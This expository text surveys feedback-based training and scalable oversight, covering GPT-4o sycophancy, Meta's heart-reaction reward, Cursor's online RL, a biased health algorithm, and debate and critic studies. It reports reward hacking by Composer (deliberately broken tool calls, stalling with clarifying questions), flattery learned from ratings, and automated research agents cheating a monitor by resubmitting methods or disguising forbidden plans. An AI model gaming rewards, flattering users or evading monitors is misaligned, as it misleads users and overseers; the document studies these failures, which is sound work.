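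OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The new reward also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, the tests would have shown the flattery as an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Hindsight makes the testers' doubts look more decisive than they may have seemed at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so we can't tell from this case how much weight such doubts deserve in general.

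OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings, but said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting might penalise advice that people come to regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people emotionally dependent on it, since they may stay satisfied for a long time.

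### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes significant advances in reducing sycophancy, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's figures. On a test where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These percentages are relative, so they could mean a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

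OpenAI based the A/B figures on a random sample of the model's answers. This is a better check than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because an answer can count as sycophantic even if the user liked it.

OpenAI also used feedback from more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and undesired responses fell by 65–80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports that a later model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version of its predecessor on tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Such improvements can apparently shrink from one release to the next, so a company has to keep testing for them.

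### Meta's training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on live users that isolates the effect of such a reward much better. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to an answer, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. At one in a thousand, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million answers.

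They then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
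| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the larger gain and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

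Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but in their own results the version with the 28% gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score. Safety scores fell for both that version and the milder one.

Goodbyes increased because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the policy learned to end conversations itself. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the more strongly trained one sometimes answered an unclear message with "Bye!" turn after turn. A home-care assistant trained this way might end a conversation with a patient before asking which medicine he had missed.

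The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to offset the bias. They suggest that a better design might reward hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness.

Otherwise, training mainly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, while the length of answers hardly changed. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked the actual rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95), but Han and colleagues warn that using it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

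Missing hearts are also hard to interpret. The reward model treats the 99.9% of answers without one as failures, but most people who get a useful answer about their tablets probably take them without giving a heart. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who liked the chatbot from the start may both give more hearts and come back more often.

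### Cursor's training on accepted code

Programmers also give feedback when they accept or reject a suggested line of code. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor, a code editor company, trains its Tab model on these choices. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The results below are the company's own figures.

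In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns more by staying silent unless the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting. To learn this, training estimates how each parameter affects the average reward $J$:

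$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. The formula makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. It requires actions from the current policy, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users before taking the next step. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

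The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which was the aim. The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the accepted code was any better, because a programmer in a hurry can accept a line with a bug in it.

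*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. The team can release a new version every five hours if it passes their tests. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The paper also describes two ways the model exploited the reward.

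Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing correctly formatted requests, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure loses 1. An attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 on average, so a broken call worth 0 is the better choice. The same arithmetic had usefully taught Tab to show nothing at times, but it taught Composer to spoil its own attempts. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

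Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training, because real users want their work done and each trick effectively becomes a bug report. That seems right for broken tool calls, which get in the user's way, but less so for flattery, which many users enjoy and don't report.

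### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A badly chosen target can do harm even when every label is accurate. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year.

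The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, it automatically nominated patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. Doctors received information about other patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

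The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The problem was that health systems spent \$1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

Suppose care costs \$2,000 a year per illness for white patients and \$1,600 for Black patients. A year of care would then cost \$8,000 for both a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. A perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score, and more data or more careful record-keeping would not change that.

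The researchers tested the effect of the target directly by training three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
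| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a team that judged models by how well they predicted future costs would have preferred the biased cost model.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same kind of model and the same inputs, so the improvement came from the new target.

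This measures which patients are selected, not whether their health improves. The new target may also miss some need, because patients who seldom see a doctor can have undiagnosed illnesses.

The doctors who reviewed the scores case by case corrected little of the bias, which came from a mistake in what the system had learned to predict. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illnesses in each band.

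Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss the case in a 2020 article that appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They point out that different causes can produce the same data. As with the pneumonia records, no one can tell from cost records alone whether a patient cost little because he was healthy or because he couldn't get an appointment.

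### The people paid to give feedback

Cursor uses its customers as a constant source of training data, while most other providers of language models, according to Jain, train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers. Company accounts contain little information about these workers. OpenAI doesn't say who, if anyone, supplied the judgements behind GPT-4o's primary reward. Han and colleagues describe Meta's annotators as experts who follow set guidelines, but don't mention pay or working hours in their account of the training.

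InstructGPT's contractors judged almost every kind of request, while the specialists who helped with OpenAI's 2025 work on distress all came from one field. This difference would fit a pattern of companies turning to experts for questions that ordinary raters can't judge well, but two projects by one company are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

Working conditions could affect the quality of feedback. If a company pays a fixed sum per comparison, a rater who spends 30 seconds on each instead of a minute doubles her hourly income but may miss more mistakes. The experiments described earlier offer only indirect evidence. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, for example, hurried workers found the right label less often than slower experts, but the two groups also differed in skill. A company could test this directly by giving similar raters the same items under different deadlines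 or rates of pay, then comparing their choices with carefully checked answers.

### What companies choose to publish

Only a deployed product has enough users to measure some effects. Hearts are so rare that Meta's test of the milder version barely detected a 9.7% change, even with a million prompts in each group. Deployment also exposes a model to people with their own goals and to parts of the product that a laboratory might leave out. Composer used broken tool calls to exploit a rule about which examples to discard, and a simulation could easily have omitted that rule.

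However, companies decide which figures outsiders see. Meta redacted the numbers behind its graph of predicted and actual hearts. Cursor reports percentage changes without the starting rates. OpenAI did not state in either of its accounts how many conversations were sycophantic or whether anyone was harmed.

Companies also decide which cases to describe. The problem with the GPT-4o update became public because users complained, while Meta and Cursor presented methods they considered successful. An update that made a chatbot slightly more flattering might please its users and never lead to an investigation, so these cases can't show how common such failures are.

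Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in the health software because they had its inputs, its scores, its target and patients' later medical records. They note that outside researchers rarely get such access. For the GPT-4o update, the equivalent would be the reward weights, versions of the model that each leave out one change, and a sample of conversations.

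## Experiments on tasks that people cannot judge unaided

Suppose the home-care company wants people to judge a million of its assistant's answers, at two minutes each. That would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 years for one person working full time. Fifty raters could finish in about four months, so the obstacle is mostly money. But if the answers concern how five medicines interact, most raters can't tell good advice from bad even in two hours, so hiring more of them won't help.

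### What better feedback can fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tractable problems, which better methods could deal with within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which could be fully solved only by a method that is no longer RLHF.

Careless mistakes by raters are tractable, because a company can pay for more time or more raters. Casper and colleagues also consider a restricted view a tractable problem. In one experiment they cite, raters watched flat images of a robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object. A second camera angle would probably have revealed this.

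Casper and colleagues list several fundamental problems. People judge difficult work poorly, even with full information and plenty of time, and misleading answers can fool them. Reward models can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. Casper and colleagues use two types of action to illustrate how preferences are distorted when raters overlook quality. Type A is always worth 1. Raters recognise type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value and score it 0 in the rest. They therefore choose A 60% of the time, although B is worth at least 4 on average.

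Casper and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary between improving RLHF and moving beyond it. A rater who reads a model's critique before choosing still supplies an ordinary preference, so such help could count as either.

### AI feedback under written principles

When there is too much for people to judge, a company can have a model do the judging. *Constitutional AI* did this for judgements of harm, starting with a model that people's preferences had already trained to be helpful:

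1. The model answers a prompt written to provoke harm.
2. Engineers show it a principle from a written list and ask it to criticise its answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. Engineers train a model to reproduce the rewritten answers.

This model then produces pairs of answers to more prompts. A judge model uses one of the principles to pick the better answer in each pair. Those choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF. According to the paper, the resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

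A judge model works quickly and without fatigue, but it has faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as sometimes brittle or exploitable. Judge models also often disagree, as they did in Song and colleagues' audit. Companies such as Anthropic still pay people to give their preferences.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

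A rubric tells the judge model what to look for. Let $s_j(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that requirement. The reward is

$$r(y) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(y)$$

Suppose the home-care company's rubric gives 0.4 points for the right dose and 0.2 each for asking which medicine the patient takes, explaining when to call a doctor and being kind. An answer that gives the wrong dose but does everything else earns 0.6, while one that gives only the right dose earns 0.4. Training would favour the first answer even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

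A verifiable reward doesn't require a judge, and its checks take very few resources, so training can use millions of them. But such checks exist only for some tasks, and they can be incomplete. If the company tests a dose calculator only on adults, a program that ignores body weight could pass every test and still recommend too high a dose for a child.

With each of these methods, people judge fewer outputs and influence the system more through the rules they write. A pharmacist who mislabels one answer adds one error to thousands of examples, but if she writes the same mistake into a principle, a rubric or a test, every relevant answer receives the wrong score and the errors don't average out. But her colleagues can read the rule, and correcting one line corrects all the scores that depend on it.

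### Critiques that help people find flaws

Rules written in advance don't help much when nobody can recognise a good answer. One approach is to have a model point out possible flaws in an answer, on the theory that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that answered a question about a longer text. Labellers looked for as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, either doing their best or planting a flaw that was hard to detect. No labeller saw the same text twice.

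Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them, each with a standard error of about five percentage points. The people who had planted the flaws also checked whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with the critiques and 73% of those written without them, so labellers weren't simply approving whatever the model suggested. Labellers also rated the model's own summaries lower when they had the critiques, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

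The improvement is large, but labellers with help still missed more than half the planted flaws. They had no time limit, although they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues found no sign, however, that models were getting better at putting all the flaws they could detect into words. To test this, they drew two answers to the same question and chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed or people's assessment of how serious the model's written criticisms were. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better answers, so the estimate contained information missing from the critiques. The gap between the two methods didn't shrink as models grew.

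### Critics trained on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to critique computer code rather than summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. Since they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic, CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4.

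For comparison, other contractors reviewed programs themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. (At that rate, a million reviews would take one person more than 400 years, so difficult work also makes the problem of volume worse.)

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers, and contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, they preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time. The 63% figure is more relevant to ordinary use, because inserted bugs resemble the ones in CriticGPT's training data. But the natural bugs came from answers in which a rater had already pointed out a clear problem, so the test couldn't include the errors people overlook, which matter most here.

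CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. The team could adjust this by choosing among candidate critiques with the score

$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of problems listed}$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces longer lists, which catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered the real problems about as well as CriticGPT alone, and included fewer invented ones. Nobody knows which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding false ones is best for training. To find out, a company would have to collect feedback and train a separate model for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

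The critic was also tested on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged such answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the data rated flawless was bad. Part of the difference should come from the critic picking out weaker answers, as intended, but part could come from reviewers being more willing to see a fault after reading about it. The study didn't train a new assistant on the improved judgements, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

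### Why debate worked in one study and barely in another

When a critic invents faults, another party needs to rebut them. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

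| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study. The 21 human judges had also passed a selection test, so ordinary raters might do worse.

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, as the earlier experiments on training for approval suggested it would, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

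In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, using only language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. They also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could read the source text. On the other tasks, where judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

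The likely explanation is that the story questions tested access to information. A verified quotation gives the judge a fact she lacked and can use at once. If she has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, she may be just as confused after hearing two arguments. For the home-care assistant, debate might work well when one debater can quote a kidney result from the patient's record, but it would probably help less when the dispute is about how five medicines interact.

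Another reason, according to Kenton and colleagues, may be that developers train language models mainly to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. People might use the arguments better, as they did in Khan and colleagues' study. Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better, since an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat.

When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own side, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Rewards based on these judgements would reinforce the adviser's wrong answers as well as its right ones. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

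### Debate experiments in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate can overcome what judges already believe, and its results support the idea that people make better judges than weaker AI models. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it ($p = 0.028$), and judges who began with less confidence gained more. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this result is no evidence of a real effect ($p = 1.0$).

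Much of the earlier research on debate used weak language models in place of people. If those models respond to debate differently than people do, such experiments may underestimate how much debate helps human raters.

Kenton and colleagues measured only whether judges picked the right answer, and didn't train a model on the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses debate to produce rewards for training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two models cooperate instead, breaking their disagreement into simpler points that a judge can verify. The paper argues that this suits judges who are much weaker than the models, because debate requires judges to see through skilled persuasion. The approach depends on finding points the judge can check, and some medical disputes may not have any.

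### Weak teachers and strong students

Another approach is to test how much a model can learn from a less capable teacher that makes mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) gave the method its name. Researchers have a weak model label examples, train a stronger model on those labels, and check the stronger model's answers against the true ones. The weak model stands in for people who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

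Let $A_w$ be the weak teacher's accuracy, $A_s$ the student's, and $A_c$ the accuracy the strong model would reach if it trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_s - A_w}{A_c - A_w}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the strong model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered $12/20$, or 60%, of the gap. A student that copied its teacher would recover nothing. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the teacher scored 78% instead, a one-point change in the student's score would change the result by 50 percentage points.

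A student model can outperform its teacher because its original training has already taught it a great deal about the subject, so the labels mainly show it which task to do. The teacher's random errors are hard to learn from a modest number of examples because they have no pattern. But a capable student can learn the teacher's consistent errors, much as large image classifiers reproduced their labellers' habitual errors in Northcutt and colleagues' study.

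*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds through theoretical analysis that a student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels is limited mainly by the teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to be accurate and to have realistic confidence in its labels, and too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. For predicting numerical quantities, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount by which they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the two disagree by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20.

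Researchers can calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) only because they have kept the correct labels. On a task that no person can judge, a company would see that the student and teacher models disagree but not which is right.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. Each has an Elo score, a rating that chess players use to predict results. If the system's rating is higher by $\Delta$, the standard formula gives the overseer a chance of winning of

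$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

The research covers debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a game about backdoors in computer code, and wargames. A model's rating in each game rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range it can't play at all, and above it further ability doesn't raise its rating. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 9% chance of winning.

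One proposal is to build a chain, in which people trust a model that oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and that each overseer gets a 400-point advantage because checking is easier than cheating. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chances are:

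| Steps | Gap per step | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, extra steps would only lower the chance of success. Engels derives the best number of steps for more realistic versions of the problem.

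According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed gap, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Because the games were played between models, the results are better evidence for the direction of the trend than for any particular forecast about human overseers.

### AI agents that do alignment research

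Researchers have also begun to automate the search for better training methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human involvement. A month later, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) extended the idea to scalable oversight, using AI agents to look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

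*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the broadest test so far. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and invented facts. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel and shared their results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

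For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This prevents the problem in the home-care rubric, where good results on minor points outweighed a wrong dose. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

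According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods generally still worked in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the team carried out the proposals. On all seven failures that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

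However, the people could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Someone who had seen even one result might have fixed the problem. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

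They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scores, some of which were high by chance. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best score would still be about 8 points above average.

For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents with human researchers in two ways. The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%, but the agents' figure averages the winners of long searches and the researchers' figure averages single attempts. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, the agents' was 20% better.

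Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no difference in 30 runs. But every agent first read a survey of published research, so even those without a starting idea had human ideas to draw on. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on the same published approach, which trains a model on answers that don't give in to the user.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples. Meta, for comparison, used more than 1.4 million human preference judgments for Llama 2. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72% of the gap. Anthropic calls the automated procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own, but that overstates the advantage. The early version had already received some alignment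 training, and the test covered only these ten failures, while a company also trains a product for many other purposes.

### When a model supplies both the work and the critique

Chen and colleagues first published their study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, arguing that this research was fairly safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." The later version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to well-characterised failures and no longer calls the benchmarks objective. The new wording is more accurate, because people decided which ten failures to study and which abilities a method must not damage, and language models graded some of the answers.

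The agents also needed supervision. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor that confirmed each case was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, and it could share the agents' blind spots.

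The home-care company would face the same difficulty with a critic. Suppose raters working alone miss 70% of dangerous dosing errors and a critic misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 14%. But if the critic comes from the same model as the assistant, and both classify a double dose as safe, the critic will not flag that error and raters will miss at least 70% of such cases. They may miss more if they take the lack of a flag as a sign that the dose is safe.

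One way for the company to check is to have a pharmacist insert wrong doses into good answers and count how many the raters and the critic find together. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. did this with summaries and code. The test measures performance only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. Chen et al. raise a similar concern about failures so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them. To find those, the company would need evidence from outside the model, such as patients' later blood tests, and a person who can decide which results are worth investigating.
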